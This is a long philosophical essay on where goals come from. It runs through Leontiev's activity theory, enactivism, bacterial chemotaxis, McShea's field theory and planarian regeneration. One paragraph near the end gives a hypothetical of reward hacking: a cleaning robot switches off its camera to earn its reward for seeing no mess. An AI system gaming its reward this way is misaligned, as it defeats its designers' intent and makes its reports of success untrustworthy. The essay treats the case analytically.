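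Leontiev's test is good, but it supports the internal view more than he seems to have noticed. The book was just as useless for the exam before the friend spoke, so only the student's belief changed, as with the house-builder who had not yet heard about the fraud.

Another of Leontiev's examples is a child in the first year of school who will not do homework, despite knowing that marks matter and that studying is a duty. The child does it when the parents forbid going out to play until it is finished. A week or two later, the child starts homework without prompting, and one day stops copying and cries because the writing is untidy and will earn a poor mark. Leontiev says that the good mark was at first an "only understandable" motive and has now become a "really effective" one. He argues that the result of an action can come to matter more than what first prompted it. He thought that new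 needs arise in this way, and that the thirst for knowledge may have begun when people sought knowledge for a practical purpose.

Leontiev presents both cases as suppositions, so they illustrate his theory without testing it. An opponent can say that the child wanted approval from the start and has merely discovered that marks bring it. To answer this, Leontiev would need examples of people who keep caring about the new thing after it stops bringing anything they wanted before. Such people do not seem rare, since many adults still practise an instrument decades after the parents who made them start have stopped listening. They now want to play for its own sake, which was not a goal they had at their first lesson.

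### Several motives and a disputed word

If an activity is defined by its motive, it is unclear how to classify an activity that has two. People often work both for the pay and to do something useful. Leontiev replied that some motives give an activity its personal sense, while others only add a push. Under socialism, he wrote, social motives give work its sense and pay is merely a stimulus. We can recognise the distinction without believing the example, for which he offers no evidence. As with the student's exam, someone could check by removing one motive at a time, offering workers the same pay for pointless work, or useful work without pay, and seeing which they accept. Many would probably refuse both, which would suggest that neither motive was enough by itself.

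A single motive is harder still to find when several people take part. Blunden (2022), in *What constitutes "an activity"?*, considers a capitalist firm whose owner wants to accumulate capital and whose workers want to earn a living and build careers. Leontiev would say that the activity has an objective motive, the social need that the product meets, which has a different personal sense for each participant. Blunden answers that the benefit to society may be a side effect that motivates nobody, and that on Leontiev's account even casinos and tobacco would supply objective motives.

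Some of the disagreement comes from the word "object", which English translators use for two Russian words. *Vygotsky and Activity Theory* explains that *obyekt* is a thing that exists independently of the subject, while *predmet* is what an activity is directed to, which may be a product that people have only imagined so far. Yrjö Engeström, a Finnish researcher who applied activity theory to organisations, uses "object" for the raw material or problem that people work on, and "outcome" for what they turn it into. In his usage a potter's object is the clay, whereas in Leontiev's it is something closer to the pot.

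Zaporozhets traced a similar problem to the cases Leontiev started from. Leontiev's concept of a goal suits the capture of an object, but people who produce things want to change the object. A hungry animal can come across meat, but the pot a potter is about to make doesn't exist yet.

Blunden also argues that Leontiev had a theory of objects and needs rather than of activity, because in his account the object exists before the activity and controls it from outside. On this reading, Leontiev would hold the external view. Blunden would look for the object within the activity, as the end toward which the participants' joint actions tend, and expects it to change as they learn. But Leontiev also wrote that things become goals or tools only within a system of human activity, so a deer would not control the actions of someone who had no use for deer. Blunden's proposal also has a problem, because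 if the owner and the workers have different aims, their actions may not tend toward any one end.

### What the object contributes

Leontiev's account gives most support to the origin reading of the interaction claim. Imprinted goslings, puppies that have tasted meat and adults who love an instrument they once had to practise all acquired ends by dealing with things or with other people. Leontiev also quotes Hegel as saying that an individual "cannot determine the goal of his acting as long as he has not acted". In the *Phenomenology of Spirit*, Hegel says only that the individual seems unable to do so, and adds that anyone who acts must also have the end in mind beforehand. Spiders and zebrafish larvae remain exceptions unless the origin reading also counts their ancestors' interactions.

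The account also partly supports the content reading. Hunger alone does not determine what an animal seeks, because two equally hungry animals can seek different things depending on what they have eaten before. But their bodies limit what they can come to seek, so they would not come to seek gravel however often they encountered it.

Leontiev's view of motives fits well with the evidence reading. He held that people are usually unaware of their motives while they act, so a psychologist cannot identify those motives just by asking. The student may not know whether he cares about history until he no longer needs to read it for the exam.

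Leontiev sometimes comes close to the constitution reading, as when he says that a need can be realised only in activity. But he also allows that a motive may exist only in imagination. The philosopher's stone could then be an alchemist's motive, although the alchemist has never had any exchange with it. In *Activity and Consciousness*, another chapter of the same book, Leontiev says that a product that does not exist yet can direct work only if the worker has an image of it. An inner image therefore directs a potter's work, much as the internal view holds. Leontiev adds that the activity is "richer and truer" than the consciousness that came before it, because the material resists and changes what the worker does. The potter may end up with a different pot from the one imagined, and may set out to make the new one next time.

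## Living systems that maintain themselves, and robots built to be situated

Like Leontiev's potter, an ant crossing a beach keeps changing what it does in response to what it meets. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, wrote about an ant that goes round a pebble and slants across a steep dune to ease the climb, taking an irregular path home that would be hard to describe. Simon argued that the irregularity comes from the surface of the beach. The ant itself may be following a few simple rules, and he suspected that much human behaviour is complicated because people's surroundings are.

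### What the beach does not explain

The beach explains the bends in the path but not where the path ends. In Simon's account, the ant has a general sense of where home is but does not foresee the obstacles. On the same beach, an ant from another nest would end up somewhere else.

Real ants carry some of this information with them. Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf (2006) let desert ants walk from their nest to some food, then lengthened the ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles as stilts. On the way back, these ants walked about 50% too far before they began looking for the nest. Ants with shortened legs began looking too soon. The distance home was the same for all the ants, so the difference in where they searched came from the ants themselves, which seem to measure distance by something like counting steps. But they get their direction partly from the sky.

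In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, took Simon's lesson nearly to its limit. Robots of the time usually built an internal model of a room and planned a route through it before moving. Brooks thought they could do without the model because "the world is its own best model", a phrase of his quoted in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026). His group's robot Herbert wandered around offices collecting drink cans. It had no central plan, only a set of simple behaviours that responded to its sensors. When the wheels stopped in front of a can, the arm reached out, and when something came between the fingers, the hand closed. If someone put a can in its hand, Herbert would carry it off just as it would a can it had found.

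Herbert shows that a machine can reach a recognisable goal without planning how, and perhaps without any inner state that represents the goal. But the engineers decided which shapes Herbert would approach and when its hand would close, and with different connections it might have collected mugs from the same desks. By the substitution test, the goal depends on how the robot is built and is not located in the office, even if no single part of the robot contains the instruction to collect cans.

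Herbert also gained nothing from the cans, whereas an ant that never gets home will die. Several biologists and philosophers have looked to this contrast for the difference between an animal's purposes and a machine's.

### A cell that makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that autopoiesis, or self-production, distinguishes living things from nonliving ones. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, which keep regenerating the network and separate it from its surroundings. The standard example is a single cell. Its chemical reactions make the membrane, and the membrane holds the reacting molecules together so that the reactions can continue. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own machines and walls.

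Kant had described trees in similar terms and thought that we must judge them to be purposive. Maturana and Varela at first insisted that living systems have no purposes at all. Each reaction in a cell depends on which molecules are present, not on what the reaction will lead to. To say that the membrane is there *for* holding the molecules together, an observer has to consider the cell as a whole, compare its earlier and later states, and relate the membrane to the result. The cell doesn't need to do this. Maturana and Varela concluded that purpose belongs to our descriptions of living systems and not to their organisation, which is a version of the observer view.

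This is a good argument against the idea that a future membrane causes the reactions that make it. It is weaker against the idea that self-maintenance is a kind of purpose, because a cell maintains itself whether or not anyone compares its states.

### Varela's change of mind

Varela came to accept that idea. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) argue that organisms really do have purposes, and that the theory of autopoiesis explains why. They rely heavily on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who began from metabolism. A stone can go on existing without doing anything, but an organism has to keep replacing the matter it consists of, so its existence is, in Jonas's words, its "own achievement".

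Weber and Varela infer that an organism has something at stake. Its basic purpose is to maintain its own identity. Whatever affects it therefore helps or threatens it, which gives it a second purpose, to make sense of its surroundings. They use "environment" for the surroundings as physics describes them and "world" for the surroundings as they matter to the organism.

Weber and Varela write that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation", but "affirmation" suggests an attitude, and so far we know only that the cell makes its own parts. Jonas's argument for this extra step was that we know from our own lives what it is to strive, and so can recognise striving in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. But our experience is evidence about us, and a homing torpedo can look as if it is striving too. *Living systems*, which compares Maturana's position with the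 newer one, points out that we normally regard such anthropomorphic language as a mistake in science, and asks whether living things are different enough to justify an exception.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, agreed that organisms have purposes but argued that self-production alone cannot account for them. In Maturana and Varela's theory, a system either produces itself or does not, so the theory allows for being alive or dead but not for being ill, tired or hungry. Suppose a cell can survive as long as its internal store of sugar is between 2 and 10 units. At 2.1 units it is producing itself just as it was at 6. We can see that it is close to death because we know the limit, but self-production alone does not make 2.1 worse than 6 for the cell.

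Di Paolo's solution was to add adaptivity. An adaptive system can, at least sometimes, distinguish changes that take it toward the limits of its viability from changes that take it away from them, and it acts to reverse the first kind. A cell at 3 units and falling then behaves differently from one at 3 and rising, for example by swimming off or switching to another food. On this account, the cell itself draws the distinction between better and worse by responding to it.

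A thermostat also responds to a difference and reduces it. Di Paolo would say that the thermostat's existence doesn't depend on the temperature of the room, whereas the cell regulates conditions it needs to keep regulating. This distinction reflects a view central to the enactive approach, that minds and purposes arise from what organisms do to keep themselves going in a world. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe the approach's main ideas as extensions of the original theory of autopoiesis, or perhaps departures from it.

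### Sugar and the bacterium

Varela's favourite example was a bacterium swimming toward sugar. Sucrose is food only for bacteria that have the enzymes to use it. Some marine bacteria live on the hydrocarbons in crude oil, which poisons many other creatures. Being food is therefore a relation between a substance and a metabolism, rather than a property of the substance alone.

The sugar exists whether or not the bacterium needs it, and Varela stressed that the bacterium's world depends on physical regularities, such as sucrose's ability to form a gradient and pass through a membrane. *Escherichia coli*, the best-studied species, alternates between swimming in a fairly straight line and tumbling, which turns it in a random new direction. It tends to keep swimming straight while the concentration of an attractant is rising and to tumble otherwise. If the sugar were spread evenly, the bacterium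 would have no direction to prefer, however much it needed sugar.

This is probably the clearest case for the content reading of the interaction claim, on which the agent and its surroundings together determine what its goal is. But the case depends on the bacterium swimming toward the sugar *because* the sugar feeds it, and in 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported evidence against this in *E. coli*. The bacteria swam toward some chemicals they could not metabolise and ignored others they metabolised extensively. Some mutants could still use a chemical but no longer approached it. Adler concluded that receptors on the surface of the cell determine what it approaches. On this view, the bacterium pursues whatever excites its receptors, which is usually food because of how the bacterium evolved.

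Later research complicated this conclusion. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* is not attracted to chemicals that resemble an attractant but are useless to it. Blocking its metabolism of one attractant eliminates its response to that attractant only. Even *E. coli* could still navigate to some extent after researchers removed most of its usual signalling machinery.

### Simulated cells without sensors

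In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (2010), Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo studied chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals, by asking how much a metabolism could do without receptors. Their simulated cell takes in one ingredient for energy and another for material, and turns them into a catalyst. The catalyst speeds up its own production but steadily breaks down, so the cell needs a continual supply of both ingredients. The more catalyst the cell contains, the more likely it is to tumble. A well-fed cell therefore turns on the spot, while a starving one runs about at random. The cell can detect its surroundings only through their effect on its metabolism.

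The researchers placed 100 of these cells evenly around a square arena with the ingredients concentrated at one point. The cells gathered there, and the result was similar over ten runs. The researchers then repeated the experiment but added a second pair of usable ingredients, spread evenly through the arena at half the peak concentration of the first. This time the cells mostly stayed where they were because they were already well fed, even though the original ingredients were as concentrated as before.

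Another experiment comes close to an ideal substitution test. Cells gathered at two foods in different corners. Halfway through, the researchers added a chemical that stopped the cells from using one of the foods. The cells left that food, although it was still there with the same gradient around it, and kept gathering at the other. In a further experiment, a food on the right of the arena attracted only cells that had already wandered into a strip on the left and picked up an ingredient they needed to use the food. This is a little like the puppies that had to eat meat before its smell made them salivate, although the cells had learned nothing.

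Egbert and colleagues conclude that being an attractant is a "relational property" that depends on the cell's state and history as well as on the chemical. They point out that such a cell could respond correctly to something that neither it nor its ancestors had met. For example, if two chemicals were each poisonous alone but nourishing together, the cell would tend to stay where it found both. In a follow-up, *Behavioral metabolution*, they treat this as a way for a cell to evaluate a new compound on the spot. If real cells can do the same, evolution need not have determined in advance everything they pursue.

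The model is a proof of concept, not evidence about how any actual species works. The researchers chose its constants by hand, partly so that it would display these effects. Moving costs the cells no energy, and the model supplies their membrane, so they don't produce their own boundary as an autopoietic system must. The simulation also fits the internal view better than the phrase "relational property" suggests. In Powers's terms, the cell behaves as if it is controlling the amount of catalyst inside it, and the foods are only means of doing so.

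Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared cells that respond to their insides with cells that respond to their surroundings. The cells could die by running out of the products of their metabolism or by accumulating so much that they burst. One kind of cell tried to keep the food around it at a fixed level, whatever its own condition. If it was weak and had more food around it than usual, it moved toward the usual level and starved, when staying to eat for a short time would have saved it. Another kind responded only to the amount of metabolic product inside it. It kept seeking richer surroundings until that amount was high enough, but by then there was so much food around it that it burst.

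Cells that responded to whether their metabolic product was rising or falling survived from more starting conditions, though some settled dangerously close to death. The most successful design used this response when the product was scarce and otherwise monitored the food outside. Egbert explains that no single level of food is always right, because how much a cell needs depends on its state.

So what is good for such a cell depends on both the cell and its surroundings. But Egbert tuned each design to survive from as many starting conditions as possible, so survival was already the standard, and the experiments could not show where it comes from.

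### Chess, smoking and vitamin C

If all purposes derive from staying alive, it is hard to see why people play chess, paint or die for others. A hunger striker knows what her body needs and refuses it. The need to survive would not explain why a chess player wants to win a particular game, or why she might skip dinner to finish it, even if chess helps people survive by sharpening their minds.

Jonas himself denied that survival was the point. If lasting a long time were all that mattered, he wrote, life should never have started, because rocks last longer. An organism maintains a particular way of living. Di Paolo and others have since extended the idea beyond metabolism. A habit such as smoking can also maintain itself, since each cigarette makes the next one more likely, and a smoker may protect the habit at the expense of her lungs. Roles and communities can persist because people act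 to sustain them. The hunger striker may be maintaining herself as a member of a movement, which requires something that conflicts with what her body needs.

This reply is plausible for habits and some loyalties. It fits chess less well, because a player aiming for checkmate is trying to end the game rather than keep it going. Perhaps she is maintaining her life as a chess player, but she could also want to win her last game before giving up chess. There is also a danger of finding self-maintenance everywhere. A traffic jam persists because cars keep joining the back as others leave the front, but nobody thinks it is trying to survive.

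What is good for a system may not be its goal, even in the simplest organisms. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C for centuries before anyone could have looked for it. Conversely, Adler's bacteria pursued chemicals that did them no good. Barrett finds a related ambiguity in Weber and Varela's use of "value". The original theory was purely proscriptive. It ruled out whatever would destroy the organism but did not specify what the organism should seek. Barrett argues that it is unclear whether Weber and Varela go beyond this, and that adaptivity, though a crucial addition, does not settle the question.

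Di Paolo's account does narrow the gap between needs and goals, since a need is more like a goal if the organism detects that it is getting worse off and acts on that. A sailor's body did not detect and act on a lack of vitamin C in particular, so the account need not say that he was seeking the vitamin. An enactivist can say that Adler's bacteria were making a mistake, and that it counts as a mistake only because they need something. That is reasonable, but it concedes that their needs did not determine what they were pursuing.

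### Whether the purpose is back inside

Weber and Varela call their position "intrinsic teleology" and describe an organism as creating a world of meaning "from within". This sounds like the internal view, except that it locates the goal in metabolism rather than intention. Sugar matters to a bacterium only because of what the bacterium is.

Their answer is that an organism does not exist complete before it interacts with the world. The membrane that separates inside from outside is itself a product of the exchange between them, and if that exchange stops, the inside soon ceases to exist. They write that no individual could be "isolated and folded into itself". The organism consists of matter passing through this exchange, which is a stronger claim than saying that it depends on its surroundings, as a fish needs oxygen.

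Still, the relation is unequal, because only the bacterium regulates its interaction with the sugar. Di Paolo makes this inequality part of what it is to be an agent. The resulting position is a compromise, in which the organism supplies the standard and the exchange determines what meets it. Dormancy is hard to explain on the stronger view that a purpose consists in the exchange itself. Some bacteria form spores that survive for years with almost no metabolism and then germinate when food returns. On the stronger view, a dormant spore has hardly any purpose, yet something about the spore determines what it will seek when it revives.

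### Machines with nothing at stake

Rafiee and Sutton apply the enactive view to current artificial intelligence. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, so this criticism comes from within the field. They ask whether a system can judge how well it is doing as it acts, and whether the criteria are its own. A thermostat-like controller can measure how far it is from a target, and a reinforcement learner can evaluate whether a whole course of action turned out well, but people chose the target and the rewards. Rafiee and Sutton also discuss systems that reward themselves for learning something new, but conclude that no artificial system yet has standards that arise from its own organisation.

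Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, agrees that the objectives of artificial systems come from outside, but proposes giving machines something like needs. A robot would track internal variables such as its battery level and the strain on its motors, each with a safe range. Its reward at each moment would be

r = r_task − λc,

where r_task is the reward for doing its job, c is a cost that grows as the internal variables leave their safe ranges, and λ sets how much that cost matters. Candia-Rivera suggests that success at the task could then not make up for serious internal damage. The formula alone does not guarantee this. If λ is 2 and the cost is 3, the robot loses 6 points, and a task worth 10 points still leaves it 4 ahead. To behave as if its survival came first, the robot would need a cost that rises without limit, or a rule that no task can override.

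A robot with a flat battery is still intact and works again when someone charges it, whereas a bacterium that stops maintaining itself falls apart. (Spores are again an exception.) This is a better objection than the one an enactivist will raise, that the engineer chose the safe ranges and λ, since no bacterium chose its own limits either. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, attributes the difference to hardware. Digital computers suppress the random fluctuations of their parts so that a program runs identically on any machine, while living things use such fluctuations to generate what they do. Kiefer holds that real desire requires a system whose thinking is inseparable from its physical activity, which excludes today's digital systems but leaves open a motivated machine of another kind.

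Kiefer also argues that a lack of real motivation predicts reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. A cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it sees no mess might switch off its camera. But animals whose survival depends on their behavior do similar things. A hungry zebrafish larva chases dots that cannot feed it. Switching off the camera shows that the robot's end differs from its designers', and the robot may be pursuing that end very competently.

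Opponents of the enactive argument can therefore accept that nothing matters to a machine and still hold that it has goals. A machine that keeps returning to the same end after disturbances has a goal in the sense that lets us predict what it will do, and possibly fear it. A goal can also be one's own even if someone else supplied it, as it is for adults who still practise the instruments their parents chose for them.

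## Direction from outside or from within: the dispute in biology since 2012

Parents and engineers can supply goals from outside, but the biologist Daniel McShea claims that whatever directs a goal-directed thing always lies outside it. He proposed this view, called field theory, in 2012 and has since developed it with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock. Their opponents, including supporters of the enactive account, think that direction comes from how a living thing is organised.

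### A field that surrounds the traveller

A sea turtle returns to breed on the beach where it hatched, using the earth's magnetic field to find its way. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, uses the turtle to explain persistence and plasticity. A turtle that a current carries off course is still inside the magnetic field and can correct its path (persistence). For the same reason, it can head home from almost anywhere in the ocean (plasticity).

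A field in this sense is any physical structure that surrounds a smaller thing, acts on it over a wide area and changes slowly compared with it. Chemical gradients and the light from a lamp are examples. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) also count the vast mosquito populations of the Arctic as a field, because they drive caribou herds toward places with fewer mosquitoes. A billiard ball that strikes another is not a field, because it acts only where the two touch.

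McShea's account answers an old worry about purpose, which is that a future outcome can seem to cause present behavior. On this account, a turtle swims home because of a magnetic field that already surrounds it, not because of its future arrival.

McShea claims that all the goal-directed systems we know have this structure, though he does not offer it as a definition of goal-directedness. He also claims that there is a good engineering reason for it. A driverless car could follow a stored list of every steering and braking movement, but one skid would make the rest of the list useless. A car that receives satellite signals can find its position after the skid and carry on. The desert ants on stilts fit this claim less well, because they measured distance by their own steps.

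### What the sun and the satellites provide

Young sunflowers turn from east to west during the day. Babcock and McShea point out that they stop under a fixed greenhouse light, although they have an internal daily clock. But Hagop Atamian and colleagues found in 2016 that sunflowers turn back toward the east at night, and that plants moved under a fixed lamp kept swinging for several days. A sunflower therefore needs the sun to maintain its daily movement, but not to direct it at every moment.

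The car is a harder case for field theory. McShea writes that the field is the only possible source of information about the goal. This is true of a homing torpedo, because the sound it follows comes from the ship. But satellite signals only allow a car to work out where it is. Two cars at the same junction receive the same signals, but one drives to the airport and the other to the hospital because their passengers chose different destinations.

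The turtle resembles the car more than the torpedo. According to McShea, young turtles learn the magnetic pattern of the area where they hatch. Two turtles from different beaches could therefore meet at the same point in the ocean's magnetic field and swim off in different directions. McShea could reply that the destination still came from outside, from the passenger or the beach. This reply supports the origin reading of the interaction claim, but the destination is now stored in the car or the turtle.

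### Two organisms in one field

McShea himself discusses a similar case, in which a neon sign beside a restaurant attracts people to the restaurant and moths to the sign, while a coyote keeps away from both. If one field can lead different animals to opposite ends, the field alone does not determine the end.

McShea answers that fields are "entity dependent in their effects". Babcock and McShea add that a field is necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness. Dung beetles, for example, use the Milky Way to roll their dung in a straight line away from the pile, and they lose their way when researchers fit them with shields that hide the sky. Most things in the Milky Way get no direction from it because they cannot respond to it.

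This reply is consistent, but if the effect of a field depends on what is in it, we cannot learn an animal's goal by describing the field.

The objection is stronger when a single organism changes direction. Babcock and McShea imagine one that moves toward light at one stage of its life and away from it at another because a gene has switched, which might suggest that the gene directs the movement. They reply that there are probably two goal-directed systems, with light directing the movement at both stages and some larger field in the body directing the switching of the gene.

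That may well explain how the gene switches. But the light only provides a line to move along, and the organism's state determines which way it goes. If an experimenter switched the gene without changing the light, the organism would turn round. Similarly, the satiety drug made starved zebrafish larvae avoid dots, although the dots themselves had not changed. So the external view seems right about how animals orient themselves, but not about what they use that orientation for.

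### Genes and intentions

Babcock and McShea argue that genes cannot be an internal source of direction in development, because a gene inside one cell contains no map of the body and no information about where in the embryo that cell is. Larger structures provide this information. In an early fruit fly embryo, for example, gradients of RNA run the length of the body, and the concentration at each point influences where the head and segments form. Babcock and McShea compare these gradients to prices, which coordinate an economy although nobody has a full set of instructions about where to work and what to buy.

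They also accept that genes mostly determine whether an embryo becomes a monkey or a bat, which by the substitution test is strong evidence that genes help determine the end. In 1932 Hans Spemann and Oscar Schotté separated the effects of genes and surrounding tissue by grafting skin from a frog embryo onto the mouth region of a newt embryo. The graft formed mouth parts, as suited its new position, but they were the suckers and horny jaws of a tadpole. The surrounding tissue determined which part of the body the graft became, while the graft's own genes determined what kind of animal that part belonged to.

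Babcock and McShea also reply that natural selection shaped both the genes and the gradients, and that selection depends on a still larger field, the ecology of the species. McShea's example is the white-throated rail, a bird that flew to the island of Aldabra and evolved into a flightless form. The sea later covered the island and the flightless birds died out. When the island re-emerged, the same ancestral species recolonised it and again lost the power of flight. McShea reasonably calls this persistent and plastic, but it concerns a lineage over many thousands of years. A chick embryo in an incubator still develops into a chicken, far from the ecology that shaped its ancestors.

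Babcock and McShea base their account of intentions on David Hume's view that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. While someone is planning to buy bread, their thoughts may wander to car keys or traffic, but the desire for bread lasts longer and keeps bringing their thoughts back to it. Babcock and McShea conclude that the desire is a field surrounding conscious thought. Larger fields, such as an advertisement or the smell from a bakery, can in turn direct the desire.

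McShea and Babcock insist that they mean "wanting field" literally. It would have to be a physical structure in the brain, with the systems for thought and movement inside it. They call the idea speculative and say that neurobiology neither contradicts nor positively supports it.

Even if such a field exists, it is inside the shopper. The internal view requires only that an intention is in the person, not that it is in the person's passing thoughts. A wanting field could also explain how an alchemist can seek a stone that does not exist, but that explanation places the goal in the alchemist's head. McShea and Babcock can accept this, since they hold that a desire can be outside thought but inside the person. But then they no longer disagree with the internal view about where a person's intention is.

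### Measuring goal-directedness

Lee and McShea set out to measure how goal-directed something is, using one number for persistence and another for plasticity. Suppose it makes N moves, of which G bring it closer to the goal, and that a fraction R of random moves would do the same. Its persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

P is 1 if every move brings it closer, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

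They applied this to recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel with a chemical attractant that was more concentrated toward one end. They noted the position of each bacterium every half-second. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves went up the gradient, which is 52.3%. Chance would give 50%, so P was (0.523 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.05. In most of the channel it was around 0.04. A bacterium's movement is only slightly biased toward the attractant, but that is enough for it to make progress over many moves.

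They measured plasticity by comparing how far something starts from the goal with the length of its path. If each extra unit of starting distance adds S units to the path, plasticity is 1/S. Anything that always goes straight to the goal scores 1. The bacteria scored 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another, farther up the gradient.

Lee and McShea also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate, using one fingertip and moving along the lines of a grid. Over 40 runs, the person could feel the warmth from an average of about four grid units away. Persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48 within that distance and between 0.09 and 0.26 from there out to twelve units. Plasticity was only 0.18. Lee and McShea infer that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, since the person scored higher than the bacteria on one and lower on the other. But they warn against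 making much of this comparison, because the tasks were so different.

The person searched more persistently where they could feel the warmth, as field theory predicts. But they began searching before they felt any warmth, because the researchers had asked them to. If the researchers had asked for the coldest spot on the plate, the person would have moved their finger away from the same warmth.

The bacterial results depend heavily on what Lee and McShea counted as the goal. The attractant was a chemical that *E. coli* cannot metabolise, so the bacteria were not approaching food. The researchers also picked the finishing lines arbitrarily and measured plasticity only in bacteria that reached them. Their method can show how strongly behaviour tends toward an end someone has already specified, but it cannot identify that end or locate the goal. They acknowledge that one must know the goal's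 location beforehand, and that internal goals such as human desires would be difficult to measure.

### Worms with two heads

Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a small piece. A trunk without its head or tail normally regrows a head at the front and a tail at the back. The cells maintain a voltage across their membranes, and channels called gap junctions let electrical and chemical signals pass between neighbouring cells.

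Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, briefly disturbed bioelectric signalling in trunk fragments of worms. According to the Allen Institute, 25% of the worms grew two heads and 72% grew one. The researchers at first thought the treatment had not affected the one-headed worms. But when they cut these worms again without further treatment, the pieces produced two-headed and one-headed worms in the same ratio as before.

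*Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes earlier work in which researchers briefly blocked gap junctions with a drug, producing two-headed worms. When the researchers later cut these worms again in plain water, the worms kept regenerating two heads, long after the drug had left their tissues.

The treatment did not alter the worms' genes. In a passage that The Scientist quotes, Durant and colleagues report that the treated worms did not differ from untreated ones in their tissues, the distribution of their stem cells or the activity of key genes that distinguish head from tail. They did find a difference in the pattern of voltages across the body. Experiments with other drugs also suggest that voltage matters. A drug that reduced the voltage across cell membranes produced worms with two heads, and one that increased it produced worms with none.

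These experiments come close to an ideal substitution test. The worms had the same genes and lived in ordinary water, but a lasting change in their voltage pattern led them to build a different body. The two-headed worms built theirs competently, growing a second head rather than a defective tail. The headless worms are weaker evidence, because the drug may have prevented them from growing a head. Overall, the experiments strongly support the internal view for the worm as a whole.

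Babcock and McShea nevertheless claim the worms as evidence for field theory, because the voltage pattern is a field larger than the cells it directs. Moving cells from a two-headed worm into the trunk of a normal one could test this. Field theory predicts that the cells would help build whatever belongs at their new position. If they did, the target would be outside each cell but inside the worm, which both sides could accept. But unlike a turtle, which does not produce the earth's magnetic field, the worm's cells jointly produce the voltages that direct them. At the level of the cells, this is the kind of exchange that the interaction claim describes.

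The voltage pattern is less clearly a target in the sense of Powers's reference value. *Counting with Cilia* presents development as a process that reduces error and can reach the correct anatomy from abnormal starting points. The two-headed worms fit this description, because they restore their unusual form after each cut. The treated worms with one head fit it less well, because they reached different ends from what looked like the same starting point, which is the reverse of plasticity.

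A change in a worm's shape also need not mean that its target has changed. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* describes a similar treatment of another kind of flatworm. The treated worms grew heads shaped like those of other species, but the heads returned to their usual shape over the following weeks. The original target seems to have survived in these worms, whereas the treatment replaced it in the two-headed worms.

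Michael Levin, who led much of this research, thinks the systems that build bodies are cognitive agents, as *Looking for keys in model organisms* explains. The experiments support the more modest conclusion that a worm can store a body plan in its pattern of voltages and return to that plan after injury.

### Goals as attractors

Durant's dissertation, *The Biophysical Regulation of Target Morphology in the Planarian Flatworm*, calls the possible body plans "multistable anatomical targets". In mathematics, a state is an attractor if a system moves toward it from a range of starting points and returns to it after small disturbances. On this view, a worm has at least two attractors, one with a single head and one with two heads, and a brief treatment can move it from one to the other.

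In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022), the systems theorist Francis Heylighen proposed that goals in general are attractors. We can see how this works in the heated room described earlier. Its temperature p rises or falls according to the gap between p and the level that the present heating would sustain. If c is a positive number that measures how quickly the room responds, the rate of change is

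dp/dt = c(ko + d − p).

The controller sets the heating at o = G(r − p). Putting this into the equation gives

dp/dt = c(kGr + d − (1 + kG)p).

With the dial at 20, k at 1, G at 99 and an unheated temperature of 5 degrees, the rate is zero when p is 19.85. The room warms below that temperature and cools above it, so 19.85 degrees is the attractor. Neither the room nor the controller has this attractor by itself, so on Heylighen's account the whole coupled system has the goal. This is close to the constitution reading of the interaction claim.

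But the attractor depends far more on the dial than on the weather, so a defender of the internal view can accept that the whole system is needed and still say that the dial sets the goal.

The more familiar objection is that attractors are too common. With the heater off, G is zero and the attractor becomes 5 degrees. The room will return to 5 degrees after any disturbance, but nobody thinks 5 degrees is its goal. The usual example is a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it is released. Heylighen excludes both cases by requiring the system to be far from equilibrium, meaning it needs a continual supply of energy to stay at its attractor. But a candle flame meets this condition. McShea reports that Heylighen also requires some autonomy or agency, which may exclude the flame but is almost as hard to explain as having a goal.

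McShea thinks goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that the ball has very little of it. One advantage of this view is that purpose need not appear suddenly with the first living thing. But field theorists then need a way to rank the ball below the beetle. McShea and Babcock count levels of structure, since a ball in a gravitational field has only one, while a beetle has systems nested within systems. But a dead beetle rolling down the bowl has nearly as much structure as a live one. They could answer that only structure that helps direct the movement counts, but we would then need to know what directs the movement before we could rank anything.

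Lee and McShea's measures do not help here either, because a marble that slides through syrup straight to the bottom of a bowl scores 1 for both persistence and plasticity, far above *E. coli*. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, gives a better reason for ranking the marble low. He argues that goal-directed behaviour arises when a thing is partly free to wander and partly directed by a field. The marble has almost no freedom, while bacteria that move up the gradient only 52% of the time have a lot.

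McShea also points out that an attractor is a feature of a mathematical space, whereas a field is a physical cause. This is a fair criticism of attractors as explanations, because knowing that a room tends toward 19.85 degrees does not tell us what keeps it there. The person who writes the equations also chooses what to include in the system, as an observer does in Alex Flint's similar idea of an "optimizing system".

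Neither account explains what it means for an agent to make a mistake. A moth that circles a lamp until it dies is following the field, and it may also be at an attractor. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, try to explain error by how an agent's goals and practised movements fit together. In one of their examples, an infant who has found a toy in one place several times watches someone hide it in another, and still reaches for the old place. They treat this as a mistake because the infant's goals and movements do not fit together. If they are right, an agent with only one goal and one fixed way of pursuing it may have no standard of its own by which to be wrong.

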